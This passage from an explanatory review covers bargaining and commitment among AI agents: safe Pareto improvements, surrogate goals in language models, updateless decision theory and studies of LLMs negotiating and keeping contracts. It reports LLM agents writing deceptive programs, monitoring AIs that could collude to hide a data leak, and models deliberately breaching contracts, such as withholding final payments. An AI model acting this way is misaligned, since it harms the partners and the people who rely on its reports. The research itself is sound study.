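(min *u*₁(*a*), min *u*₂(*a*)), with each minimum taken over all *a* in *E*.

In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Slot 3 is not efficient, because moving to slot 1 would help assistant 1 without hurting assistant 2. Among the efficient outcomes, assistant 1 does worst in slot 2 and assistant 2 does worst in slot 1, and each gets a payoff of 1 there. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (1, 1), the same payoffs as slot 3.

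DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each player does at least as well if it is willing to accept this much. Suppose assistant 1's program would end in a clash with some partner. Assistant 1 can add to its set every outcome that gives the partner exactly 1 and itself at least 1. If the partner accepts none of these, nothing changes. If it accepts one, assistant 1 gets at least 1 instead of 0. When both assistants extend their sets this way, both sets contain (1, 1), so neither assistant gets less than 1.

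The partner could still spoil this by removing outcomes from its own set in response, so DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that it won't. They argue that assistant 1 has given it no reason to, since none of the added outcomes gives the partner a payoff above 1. If assistant 1 also offered slot 2, the partner could stop accepting slot 1 and hold out for a payoff of 3. They also assume that a player adds outcomes to its set when doing so doesn't change its expected payoff, because the proof shows only that adding them doesn't lower it.

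The players can't always do better than this minimum. In the scheduling game, it gives them a total of 2, although slot 1 or slot 2 would give them 4. In some games it guarantees no improvement over the old terms. When the hospital and the supplier bargained over the price of isolated processors, for example, each side's worst efficient price left it no better off. The theorem is more useful when the players choose among a few fixed compromises than when they divide money.

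The theorem also requires complete information, meaning that each program has access to both players' payoffs. The hospital's agent doesn't know what the leak costs the supplier, so it can't calculate the efficient outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave such cases to future work. They also assume players can verify the structure of each other's programs, which might be possible with a blockchain contract but isn't with a neural network.

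### Improvements that preserve the original game

Renegotiation is one way to make a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. Players change their instructions so that no one ends up worse off, whatever would have happened under the original instructions. For example, two countries about to fight over territory could instead hold a lottery in which each has the same chance of getting the land as it had of winning the war. If the lottery matches those chances, the countries don't have to agree on who deserves the land.

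Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, do this without predicting how the players will behave. The players first commit to real moves and payments that depend on the moves they then write down in a "token game". In one example, two drivers play Chicken, but the second can also concede, which gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never concede voluntarily, because swerving is always better for it, but a joint commitment can use this option.

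| What the drivers write | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What they have agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

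Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5. Since every payoff changes by the same formula, each driver has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the drivers will write down the moves they would otherwise have made. Every result is then at least as good for both drivers as it was before. The agreement still includes a chance of a crash because removing it would make daring more attractive, just as slot 3 made insisting more attractive in the scheduling game.

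Agents may not need to read each other's code for this. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies versions in which players can check afterwards whether everyone kept their promises. An escrow deposit could enforce such a promise.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine moves per player. Token games with payments produced improvements much more often than earlier methods, and the improvements were larger. But random payoffs may not resemble the conflicts that real agents face. Payments also tended to make it harder to choose among the possible improvements, because each player prefers the one that pays it more. The players don't have to agree on how the original game would end, but they may still have to bargain over how to improve it.

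The method works in more games if outsiders can take part. In ordinary Chicken, where the highest possible total payoff is 6, the drivers could commit to swerving whatever they write. They then make payments so that each ends up with the payoff that the written moves would have given it. If both write "dare", each has to give up 12, and the 24 goes to an outsider who bought the right to it beforehand. The drivers split what the outsider paid and never crash. If the outsider thinks each driver will write "dare" one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Almost any game where the players' interests are not completely opposed can be improved this way, provided that somebody who can't influence the game will pay for the right.

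### Surrogate goals in language models

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement designed for threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017. Suppose a rival threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking a business unless the owner's agent leaves a market. The owner could make the agent care as much about preventing the rival from burning 100 dollars as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and the owner suffers no harm if the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat. For this to work, the rival must believe that the agent cares about burned money.

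In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. They tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

Simply explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. A three-step method did much better. The model first decided whether it faced a threat to burn money, then translated any such threat into the corresponding ordinary one, and responded to the translation in a new conversation that contained no sign that the real threat was harmless. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) matched the original responses slightly more closely but had more side effects. In situations without threats where a model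 could stop money from being burned, the three-step method changed its behaviour by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9.

Oesterheld and colleagues did not include a second agent that chose which threat to make, so the experiment doesn't show that threateners would switch to the harmless one. The models' only options were to give in or refuse. If an agent could instead respond to the attack by running its own advertisements, it is unclear what the matching response to burned money would be.

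### What language models do with each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right for 88% of the programs when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and for 84% when they replaced all the names with meaningless strings. Current models may do better. But a model that misjudges one program in eight would be an unreliable basis for a commitment, and real partners have a reason to write misleading code.

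They then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each match of ten rounds, the agents could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can collect coins at each other's expense. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive when it helped.

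Deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents and exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. But when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types became more common, cooperation didn't always survive. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established.

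The programs relied on reading their opponent's current code mostly in the first match. After that, the agents adapted to what they had seen in earlier matches. Adapting to past matches resembles reputation more than program equilibrium, and it wouldn't help two agents that meet only once.

### Partial transparency and collusion

Real agents usually have only partial knowledge of each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program it faces. They prove that transparency achieves nothing if each player can always secretly substitute a program that looks the same to its partner but acts differently. The only stable outcomes without randomising are then those of the original game, such as mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A principal makes this kind of substitution when it shows a partner its agent's friendly prompt and then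 deletes the prompt.

They also simulated eight simple programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that a signal removes. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that it faced a suitable partner. When programs required 80% confidence, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required 50% confidence, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the signals came from the programs' code instead of their behaviour. When programs required certainty, cooperation required full transparency.

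These exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. Under the other answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The results support the idea that agents may need only partial knowledge of each other to keep a bargain.

Mutual cooperation between AI systems is not always good for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in systems that are supposed to check and report on each other. If two such systems would both benefit from staying silent, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma means colluding against the people who rely on their reports. The transparency that lets a hospital's agent trust a supplier's agent could also help both of them hide a leak from patients.

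### When the game itself changes

Renegotiation programs revise a bad outcome in a game that both players already know. DiGiovanni and colleagues define a renegotiation function over a fixed set of actions with fixed payoffs, but an unforeseen event can change both.

Suppose the hospital and the supplier had used renegotiation programs in January, with "run on 100 processors" and "stop" as the possible actions. In May, the programs would still use January's payoffs, find nothing to improve and keep the service running, although the supplier now loses money on it and patients' records are leaking. Even if the programs could detect the leak, they couldn't choose isolated processors, because that action isn't on their list. Safe Pareto improvements have the same limitation. They don't require predicting how the players will behave, but they do require knowing the players' options and payoffs.

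A rule for unlisted games would need to take the partner's code and a description of the new game as inputs, and both programs would have to receive the same description. If the supplier's program receives a description that includes the leak and the hospital's doesn't, their renegotiation functions will probably give different results, in which case step 5 will carry out the default outcome, which exposes more records. A safer rule would first pause the service for an independent inspection and use the escrow deposit described earlier to discourage false alarms.

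The rule would have to refer to payoffs, since nobody can list the new actions in advance. For example, it could require the programs to find the option with the highest total payoff and split the gain over the old terms equally. Moving to isolated processors after the leak adds 40,000 dollars a month to the total, so each side should gain 20,000, which puts the price of the new service at 20,000.

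But this calculation depends on honest figures, and only the supplier knows what the leak costs it. If the expected claims are *L* dollars a month, the rule sets the price at 40,000 − *L*/2 dollars. A supplier that expects claims of $40,000 but reports $20,000 would get a price of $30,000 instead of $20,000, because it would seem to need a new deal less. The supplier would therefore gain by understating the danger to patients. Maskin and Tirole's system of challenges and fines is meant to prevent such lies, but it works only if the agents can't renegotiate the fines.

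The programs would also need a way to determine what their defaults do in the new game. "Always slot 1" has no meaning if the principals exchange letters instead of meeting. Someone would have to decide what the old instruction implies in the new situation, and the two sides could disagree. An agent that has only just conceived of the leak may also want to change its default, and it would then be unclear which old commitments should still bind it.

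*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. Such a model could probably read a description of a new game and suggest a sensible translation. But its partner would have to trust the model's judgement about an event nobody had tested it on. Duclaux and colleagues note that an agent known only through tests can deviate undetected on any other input.

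## Commitments made before all possibilities are known

An agent that thinks of a new possibility has to decide whether its old commitments still bind it. It would face this problem less often if it thought longer before committing. But the side that commits first does better in many bargains, so agents have a reason to commit while they still know little.

### The commitment race

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the pressure to commit first among agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten a partner it expects to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat, however unfairly the threat arose. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel therefore wins. When two agents divide a sum of money, the one that commits first can gain in the same way.

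"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not the order in which they act. If A works out what B will commit to before making its own commitment, A will adapt to B, even if B acts a year later. An agent can therefore lose the advantage of committing first by thinking about its partner too early. Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but Kokotajlo expects each to commit sooner than it otherwise would.

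Hurried commitments can clash even when both sides mean to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying by different theories of fair division. Suppose A and B share a machine. B can earn 10 as long as A earns no more than 5, and each further unit for A reduces B's earnings by 2. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives A 5 and B 10. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could earn, which is about 6.7 each. If B demands 10 under the Nash solution and A demands 6.7 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, each will see the other as a bully, and they will fight if both have made their resolve permanent.

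An AI system might bind itself for life on a whim by changing its own code, which people can rarely do. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that a superintelligent system could deal with them, though it accepts that whoever commits before seeing the other side's commitment seems to benefit too much. This argument does little to help less capable agents that have to commit earlier.

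### Following the plan that looked best at the start

An updateless agent makes many commitments at once. It follows the plan that had the highest expected value under the probabilities it held at some earlier point. It can still learn, because a plan can include different actions for different discoveries. But it doesn't use a discovery to recalculate which plan is best.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024), a paper on updateless decision theory (UDT), illustrates this with a standard puzzle. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. After heads, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a plan to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses 100 dollars, so an agent that updates on the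 toss refuses. An updateless agent follows the plan and pays.

This disposition could make promises credible without a court. An updateless supplier that agreed to a fixed price because it was a good bet in January would still deliver after costs doubled, and a hospital that could predict this would trust it. The weakness is that the supplier still judges its plans from its standpoint in January. If it had never conceived of the leak, its best plan from that standpoint might be to run the program every night until December.

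### Alice and the driver who never yields

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) study this weakness in a version of Chicken. Alice faces a predictor that foresees what she will do and chooses its best move. She sees that move before making hers. If she would dare no matter what she saw, the predictor yields and she gets 0, her best result. If she would yield to a dare, the predictor dares and she gets −1. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10. Alice therefore plans to always dare.

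Now add a second type of predictor, one that dares whatever Alice plans to do. Macé and colleagues call it "crazy", but it could be quite rational. It might, for example, have committed itself to some principle of fairness that Alice has never thought of. Let *p* be the probability that she faces this stubborn type. Always daring is worth

(1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−10) = −10*p*.

Yielding to a dare is worth −1, because both types will then dare. Alice should plan to yield if *p* is above one-tenth.

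So far Alice has known about both types of predictor. Suppose instead that she starts out unaware that stubborn predictors exist. She plans always to dare and expects the predictor to yield, but it dares too. Her model of the game did not allow for this, and she now realizes that a predictor might be stubborn.

A closed-minded Alice would keep to her plan as if the thought had never occurred to her. This is consistent, but she may crash into a driver whose existence she now suspects. Keeping to the plan isn't always possible either, since a newly discovered rule might forbid the planned action.

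An open-minded Alice works out what probability she should have given to stubborn predictors at the start, had she known of them, and follows the plan that is best under that revised prior. She does not count the dare as evidence about which type she is facing. If she did, she would yield to every dare, since −1 is better than −10, and ordinary predictors would always dare. Instead, she yields only if stubborn predictors are likely enough under the revised prior to have been worth planning for.

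### Planting the thought

Suppose Alice's revised prior puts *p* at 30%, so she will yield. An ordinary predictor can foresee this too. If the predictor yields, Alice never thinks of stubborn predictors, so she dares and gets 0. If it dares, the dare makes her think of them, and she yields. The ordinary predictor therefore dares, and Alice gets −1.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some partner does best by making it aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that partner than it would have done under its old plan. They define two open-minded policies:

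- **Ex-ante optimal:** after each growth in awareness, follow the plan that is best by the revised prior.
- **Unexploitable:** do the same, unless revising the plan would make the agent exploitable. In that case, keep to a plan that was acceptable before.

The table compares four versions of Alice. Each entry gives her response to a dare and her average payoff by the revised prior.

| | *p* = 5% | *p* = 30% |
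|---|---|---|
| Updates on everything she sees | Yields, −1 | Yields, −1 |
| Closed-minded | Dares, −0.5 | Dares, −3 |
| Open-minded, ex-ante optimal | Dares, −0.5 | Yields, −1 |
| Open-minded, unexploitable | Dares, −0.5 | Dares, −3 |

When *p* is 30%, only yielding is optimal and only daring is safe from manipulation, so no policy can have both properties in every game. The two properties conflict when a partner can reveal something that changes the agent's plan in the partner's favour, and the change is still worthwhile because of the other partners the agent might have met. In this game the unexploitable Alice acts just like the closed-minded one, but she would still revise her plan after a discovery that no partner could use against her.

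### What the open-minded policy gains

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal policy, and think the other policy gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. Some readers who commented on their essay asked what the approach gains. One objected that any way of revoking a commitment loses value in Chicken, where a commitment works only because it is firm. Another pointed out that agents would still race, but now to behave in unexpected ways, so that their partners would become aware of the behaviour, revise their priors and give in.

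The reply was that Alice does no worse than if she had known about stubborn predictors all along. With *p* at 30%, she would have planned to yield from the start, and ordinary predictors would have taken advantage of that too. By her revised prior, risking a loss of 1 to an ordinary predictor is worthwhile because yielding avoids a loss of 10 to a stubborn one.

This reply is convincing if *p* is right, but Macé and colleagues deliberately leave open how Alice should set it. They mention the principle of indifference, which gives each possibility the same probability, as an unrealistic example. Under that rule, one dare would raise *p* from nothing to 50%, and any predictor could make Alice yield. A more cautious rule might give each newly imagined kind of stubborn partner 3%, but a partner that suggested four kinds would bring the total to 12%, which is still enough to make her yield. Reverse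 Bayesianism doesn't settle how much probability a new possibility should get, so how easily others can manipulate the open-minded policy depends on the rule Alice uses.

One reader proposed that Alice reserve some probability from the start for "something I haven't thought of". This could stop her from making the worst commitments, much as the hospital's contract could have mentioned "any other fault that endangers patient data". But reserving that probability doesn't settle what she should do once she has thought of the specific possibility.

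An open-minded agent might also want to make itself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues list three possible reasons: reconsidering takes computation, the agent may fear that it will come to hold beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, and partners may find a fixed plan easier to predict, which makes it a more effective commitment. In the third case, making a commitment credible conflicts with keeping it open to revision.

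### Demski's defence and the replies

Demski's essay gives another argument for open-mindedness. Puzzles about updateless agents usually supply the correct probabilities, but a real agent has to learn what situation it is in, and strict updatelessness can prevent this. Suppose an agent starts out assigning a 50% chance to a world ruled by lizards, who richly reward anyone who plans to update in the ordinary way. Even after the agent learns that it is on Earth, it will refuse to pay the predictor in the coin puzzle, because its original plan gives the lizard world as much weight as this one.

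Demski considers a compromise called eventual learning, in which the agent's standpoint slowly moves forward in time. An agent might, for example, act on the beliefs it held when it was a tenth of its current age. Suppose the predictor returns every week to ask for another 100 dollars because of the same toss. A strict updateless agent pays forever. The agent with a moving standpoint learns the result in week 1 and starts acting on it in week 10, after paying 900 dollars. If the predictor tossed a new coin each week, this agent would keep paying, because the latest result would always be too recent to count.

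Demski offered this mainly to show that updateless agents can fail to learn, and did not fully endorse it as a rule. For commitments, such a delay would protect an agent from ideas planted just before a deadline, but it would also leave the supplier running the program for weeks or months after discovering the leak.

The compromise goes beyond the original proposal, in which an agent revises its prior only because it thinks of a new possibility or finds better principles for setting probabilities. Demski's reference entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) uses the term broadly, for any approach that allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

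A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubted that any general compromise exists between updating on new information and not updating. An agent that never updates stays stuck with its first beliefs, but updating can lead it into traps. The commenter argued that nobody can tell in advance which updates are safe, since a partner might exploit an agent for learning anything at all, including which beliefs it endorses, and recommended studying which traps agents are likely to meet in practice. Demski answered that an agent facing many similar choices can update in some and not in others, and so get part of both benefits. The commenter replied that the agent must still choose between the two each time.

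Chicken gives each of them some support. Suppose Alice responds to a dare by picking her move at random, and the predictor can foresee the odds but not the outcome. Under the Chicken payoffs used at the start, the predictor gets 3 for daring when Alice yields, 1 for yielding when she dares, and 0 for a crash. It will yield if she would dare in response more than two-thirds of the time. If she sets her odds slightly above that, her expected payoff is 0 against an ordinary predictor, about −7 against a stubborn one, and about −7*p* overall. She can now hold firm until *p* reaches about 14% instead of 10%. Above that, she faces the same dilemma as before.

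In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski turned the defence into a concrete proposal. The motivating example is an AI system that thinks people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows. It will soon find out which, but under either hypothesis, the thing people value also counts in the world where the other hypothesis is true. Making rainbows in both worlds scores 100 on average and following the evidence scores 95, so an updateless system would make rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

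Demski's solution treats the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. If they can't agree, the system updates on the evidence. Otherwise it chooses the plan that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback. This rules out making only rainbows, because the puppy hypothesis would lose everything.

This protects an unlikely hypothesis from total neglect, but it would work badly for Alice if ordinary and stubborn predictors counted as separate hypotheses. Her fallback is to yield to every dare, which is worth −1 under both. Any plan that made her more likely to dare would lower her payoff under the stubborn hypothesis, so no bargain could include it. She would yield even if *p* were one in a thousand, so a predictor could make her yield just by getting her to think of the stubborn type. Counting both types as one hypothesis would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how to group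 possibilities that nobody has thought of yet. Demski acknowledges the related weakness that two directly opposed hypotheses can block every improvement.

Critics of open-mindedness also argue that an agent that departs from updatelessness has a reason to rewrite itself to become fully updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that no known theorem showed that updateless agents would keep their decision procedure either. That reply is weaker now, because *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that use one of several versions of updateless decision theory would keep it.

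### Telling a discovery from a planted idea

A planted idea can be true of other agents even when it is false of the agent that planted it. For example, the ordinary predictor misleads Alice about itself, but drivers who never yield may well exist. Alice has to ask both whether the possibility is real and whether it applies to this partner.

Ordinary and stubborn drivers both dare against an agent that yields, so Alice cannot tell them apart by a dare alone. Against an agent known never to yield, the ordinary type gives way and the stubborn type crashes. Suppose every stubborn driver has a record of such a crash, no ordinary driver has one, and Alice plans to yield only to drivers with a record. Ordinary drivers then give way to her, so they cannot exploit her, and she loses 1 only to the stubborn ones, for an average of −*p*. If *p* is 30%, her average is −0.3, which is better than yielding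 to everyone (−1) or to no one (−3). Even if a fifth of ordinary drivers could forge a record, her average would be only −0.44. Good evidence about the partner can therefore remove much of the conflict between the two open-minded policies.

Before it knows which possibilities it will face, an agent could adopt a general rule of revising a commitment only on evidence that would probably look different if its partner were bluffing. If it could read its partner's program, the agent could also run that program against a copy of itself that always dares, to see whether the program gives way.

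This test fails if partners become stubborn in order to make Alice yield. Once program owners know that she yields to programs that never give way, they have a reason to submit such programs, which will pass the test because they really are stubborn. This can't happen in the model of Macé and colleagues, where chance picks the predictor's type whatever Alice plans. Outside the model, *p* should be the share of partners that would stay stubborn even if they knew she would never yield. If 30% of programs are stubborn today but only 5% would be if they knew that, she loses 0.5 on average by always daring and 1 by yielding, so she should always dare. But she can observe that 5% only after she has started doing so, which risks some crashes. Renegotiation programs could limit the damage from a clash by guaranteeing each side a minimum payoff, if both sides had adopted them beforehand.

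Claims about the outside world are easier to check than claims about a partner's resolve. An independent engineer could run the hospital's program on a sealed machine with invented patient records and look for traces of those records in other programs' results. The test's outcome wouldn't depend on why the supplier had raised the matter.

The supplier's motive is weaker evidence, because the supplier would gain from new terms whether it had invented the leak or the leak were real and exposed it to claims. Such a motive is a reason to run the test, as is a report that arrives an hour before a deadline. In the meantime, the hospital's agent can accept an emergency pause, like the one modelled on the WTO's 200-day measure, without agreeing to a new price.

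The test can't show when the supplier found out about the leak. Only the supplier's dated internal records would reveal that. A supplier that discovered the leak in February could have kept quiet until processor prices rose, then announced it in May to reopen the contract. The leak would be real, and the hospital's agent would be right to revise its plans, but the supplier would have chosen the moment that suited it best.

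## How language-model agents write and keep incomplete agreements

A company could already have a language model act for either party to the hospital's contract. Two studies from 2026 tested whether such agents write terms to cover known uncertainties, and whether they keep an agreement once it becomes inconvenient.

### Negotiating a catering contract

Sajja and colleagues built ContractSim for *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. In this simulation, two agents negotiate a contract in ordinary English and then carry it out. In the main version, a caterer sells pizza, pasta and soup to a customer, and the two can bargain for up to 50 rounds. The contract then runs for 11 weeks, which alternate between the customer paying (six weeks) and the caterer buying ingredients and delivering dishes (five weeks).

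The researchers created six settings with different levels of uncertainty. In the two most uncertain, mozzarella costs either 1 or 3 dollars a unit, an order for six units may bring only three, and up to two leftover units of each ingredient spoil before the next delivery. The caterer's prompt gives the odds of all these events. The customer doesn't know the odds and sees only the dishes that arrive.

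Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine pairings and reached a contract in 159 of 162 attempts. In the four settings with little or no uncertainty, every pairing produced contracts that benefited both sides. Only 3 of the 9 pairings did so in one highly uncertain setting, where the dishes were worth less and the caterer started with 20 dollars. In the other highly uncertain setting, where the dishes were worth more and the caterer started with 40 dollars, 7 pairings did. Even in the hardest setting, a simple program that gradually lowered its demands found some good deals without seeing its partner's private information.

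The agents' contracts contained no contingency clauses. Such a clause could let the caterer replace a missing pizza with two portions of pasta, let the customer deduct the value of missing dishes from its next payment, or let the caterer make up a shortfall the following week (a rollover clause).

Suppose a caterer has a 90% chance of making each of five weekly deliveries in full. Its chance of making all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A rollover clause lets it add any shortfall to the next week's delivery, so it breaches only if it falls short two weeks in a row or in the final week. If it still has a 90% chance of making the larger delivery after a shortfall, its chance of keeping the contract rises to about 87%.

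When the researchers told the agents to consider contingency clauses, the agents wrote them, but the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to keep. The original prompts may also have discouraged flexible terms, since they required an exact price for each dish and exact quantities and payments for every week, and ruled out later renegotiation.

### Three kinds of contractor

To judge whether agents keep a contract, Sajja and colleagues treat it as a constraint on what both sides do together. Let τ be the full record of payments and deliveries, and let *C*(τ) be 1 if the record satisfies the contract and 0 if it doesn't. A pair of plans π complies with the contract if

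P(*C*(τ) = 1 | π) ≥ 1 − ε.

They set ε at 5%, so a plan can comply even if rare bad luck would prevent a delivery. They then define three kinds of contractor:

- **Complier:** chooses the most profitable plan that meets this condition, expecting its partner to comply too.
- **Exploiter:** chooses the most profitable plan against a complier, whether or not it keeps the contract. A complying customer pays on schedule whatever arrives, so an exploiting caterer buys no ingredients and delivers nothing.
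- **Conditional complier:** acts as a complier until it sees its partner break the contract, then stops paying or delivering.

In this framework, a contract can be incomplete because it permits several plans or because the parties can't satisfy it in some situations. The hospital's contract has neither defect, so an agent that followed the complier's rule would keep running the program after the leak.

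The conditional complier is also harsh on partners who meet a real surprise, because it stops dealing with them after any violation that the contract doesn't forgive, whatever the reason.

### How often the agents breached

Sajja and colleagues generated 180 contracts and gave them to the agents, to test how they keep contracts separately from how they write them. The table shows how often each agent breached first against a conditional complier. A later model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' reasoning and judged which of these breaches were deliberate.

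| | Breached as customer | Deliberate | Breached as supplier | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |
| Conditional complier | 0% | – | 3% | – |

The shares of deliberate breaches exclude cases with no usable reasoning, including 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches as a customer. Most of Gemini's breaches as a supplier were planning failures, in which it meant to deliver but ran out of ingredients or cash.

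GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid until all the dishes had arrived and then withheld the final payment. A supplier that delivers only as long as it is paid cannot protect itself against this, because it has nothing left to withhold. One Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered on time at first, then stopped because the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients.

The agents breached about as often when a careful contractor had a 95% chance of keeping the contract as when it had a 55% chance, so difficulty doesn't explain these rates. The agents were hard to exploit. When a partner never performed, they stopped performing in about 90% or more of the relevant games, although Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 20 dollars as a supplier before it stopped.

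The story around the game also affected how often the models breached first. The researchers relabelled one highly uncertain catering setting as an AI company buying computing services, with every amount a thousand times larger. Averaged over both roles and several kinds of partner, Claude Opus 5's rate of breaching first rose from 32% to 57%, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 58% to 70%, and Gemini's from 24% to 27%.

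### What instructions and incentives changed

The standard prompts told the agents to maximise their own profit or utility. The researchers then added an instruction not to be the first to break the contract, or a warning that the agent could lose future contracts with the same partner if it broke this one. Breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

The agents earned less as a result. Customers' earnings fell toward the conditional complier's, which suggests that customers mainly lost what they had gained by breaching. Suppliers' earnings fell well below that level, so they must also have planned less efficiently than a program that kept the same contracts.

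The warning about future contracts described a real incentive that a marketplace could provide. Let *R* be an agent's payoff from a contract that both sides keep, *T* its payoff from breaching while its partner complies, and *P* its payoff when neither performs. Let δ be the chance of another contract after each one. If the partner stops performing for good after the first breach, complying is at least as profitable as breaching when

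*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

As a customer facing a conditional complier, GPT-5.6 Sol ended with 366 dollars on average, while a customer that kept its contracts ended with 344. A customer that neither pays nor receives dishes keeps its budget of 200. These averages put the threshold for the chance of further business at 22/166, or about 13%, so even a modest chance could outweigh the gain from breaching, provided the partner can recognise the agent or its principal next time.

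### Contracts in code and in ordinary language

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares different ways of recording what agents agree. The agents cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for the neutral corners. An agent gets 20 points for reaching the far corner, plus 5 for each chip it has left, but nothing if it doesn't get there.

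In one version, players trade chips on the spot. In the other, they promise to pay for each other's later steps, and can break those promises. Before play begins, the agents may also negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- **Squares in code:** a structured list states who will pay for which square. A program makes each payment automatically.
- **Points in code:** each player promises some of its points to the other if it reaches the corner, and a program transfers them at the end.
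- **Ordinary language:** the negotiation itself serves as the contract. Before each step, a separate model reads the conversation and decides whether it covers that step.

The researchers tested six models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 80 boards. The table shows how often both players reached the corner.

| | Trading on the spot | Promises to pay later |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 65% | 60% |
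| Squares in code | 71% | 79% |
| Points in code | 66% | 62% |
| Ordinary language | 53% | 57% |

The list of squares helped most when agents would otherwise have had to rely on promises. When players swap chips immediately, neither has to trust the other, so a contract helps less.

The list of squares also protected a reliable agent from an unreliable one. On boards where each player needed the other and the smaller Qwen-3-30B moved first, GPT-4.1 kept 34 of its 43 promises to Qwen, while Qwen kept 6 of 102. GPT-4.1 averaged 3 points in these games and Qwen averaged 52. With the list, their averages rose to 49 and 65.

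On unequal boards, where only one player needed help, contracts were less successful. With promises but no contract, no game left both players better off than they would have been alone. Both gained in 6% of games with the list of squares, 9% with the ordinary-language contract and 10% with the points contract. The list raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but gave the stronger player no clear gain, so a self-interested stronger player had little reason to sign.

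Under points contracts, only one player was due any points from the other on 39% of the unequal boards. When GPT-4.1 held the stronger position, it negotiated a net 12.9 points if both players could see each other's chips and routes, compared with 5.1 if this information was hidden. An agent that reveals how much it needs a deal may therefore give up more points to get it.

### When the wording doesn't fit

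A list of squares doesn't cover other routes, so a player that takes one must use its own chips or arrange a new trade. If a player that promised a chip has run out, the program immediately cuts that player's score to zero, whatever the reason for the shortage.

The points contract works better when the route changes because it depends only on who reaches the corner. Maskin and Tirole similarly proposed writing contracts in terms of payoffs instead of physical details. But the points contract doesn't oblige either player to help with any particular step.

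The model that reads an ordinary-language contract can interpret a vague phrase, but it decides only whether the agreement covers a step, so it can't fill a gap as an arbitrator would. Wyse and colleagues found three mistakes among the 1,155 steps it approved, each involving a square near one the players had discussed. They don't report how often it wrongly refused a step.

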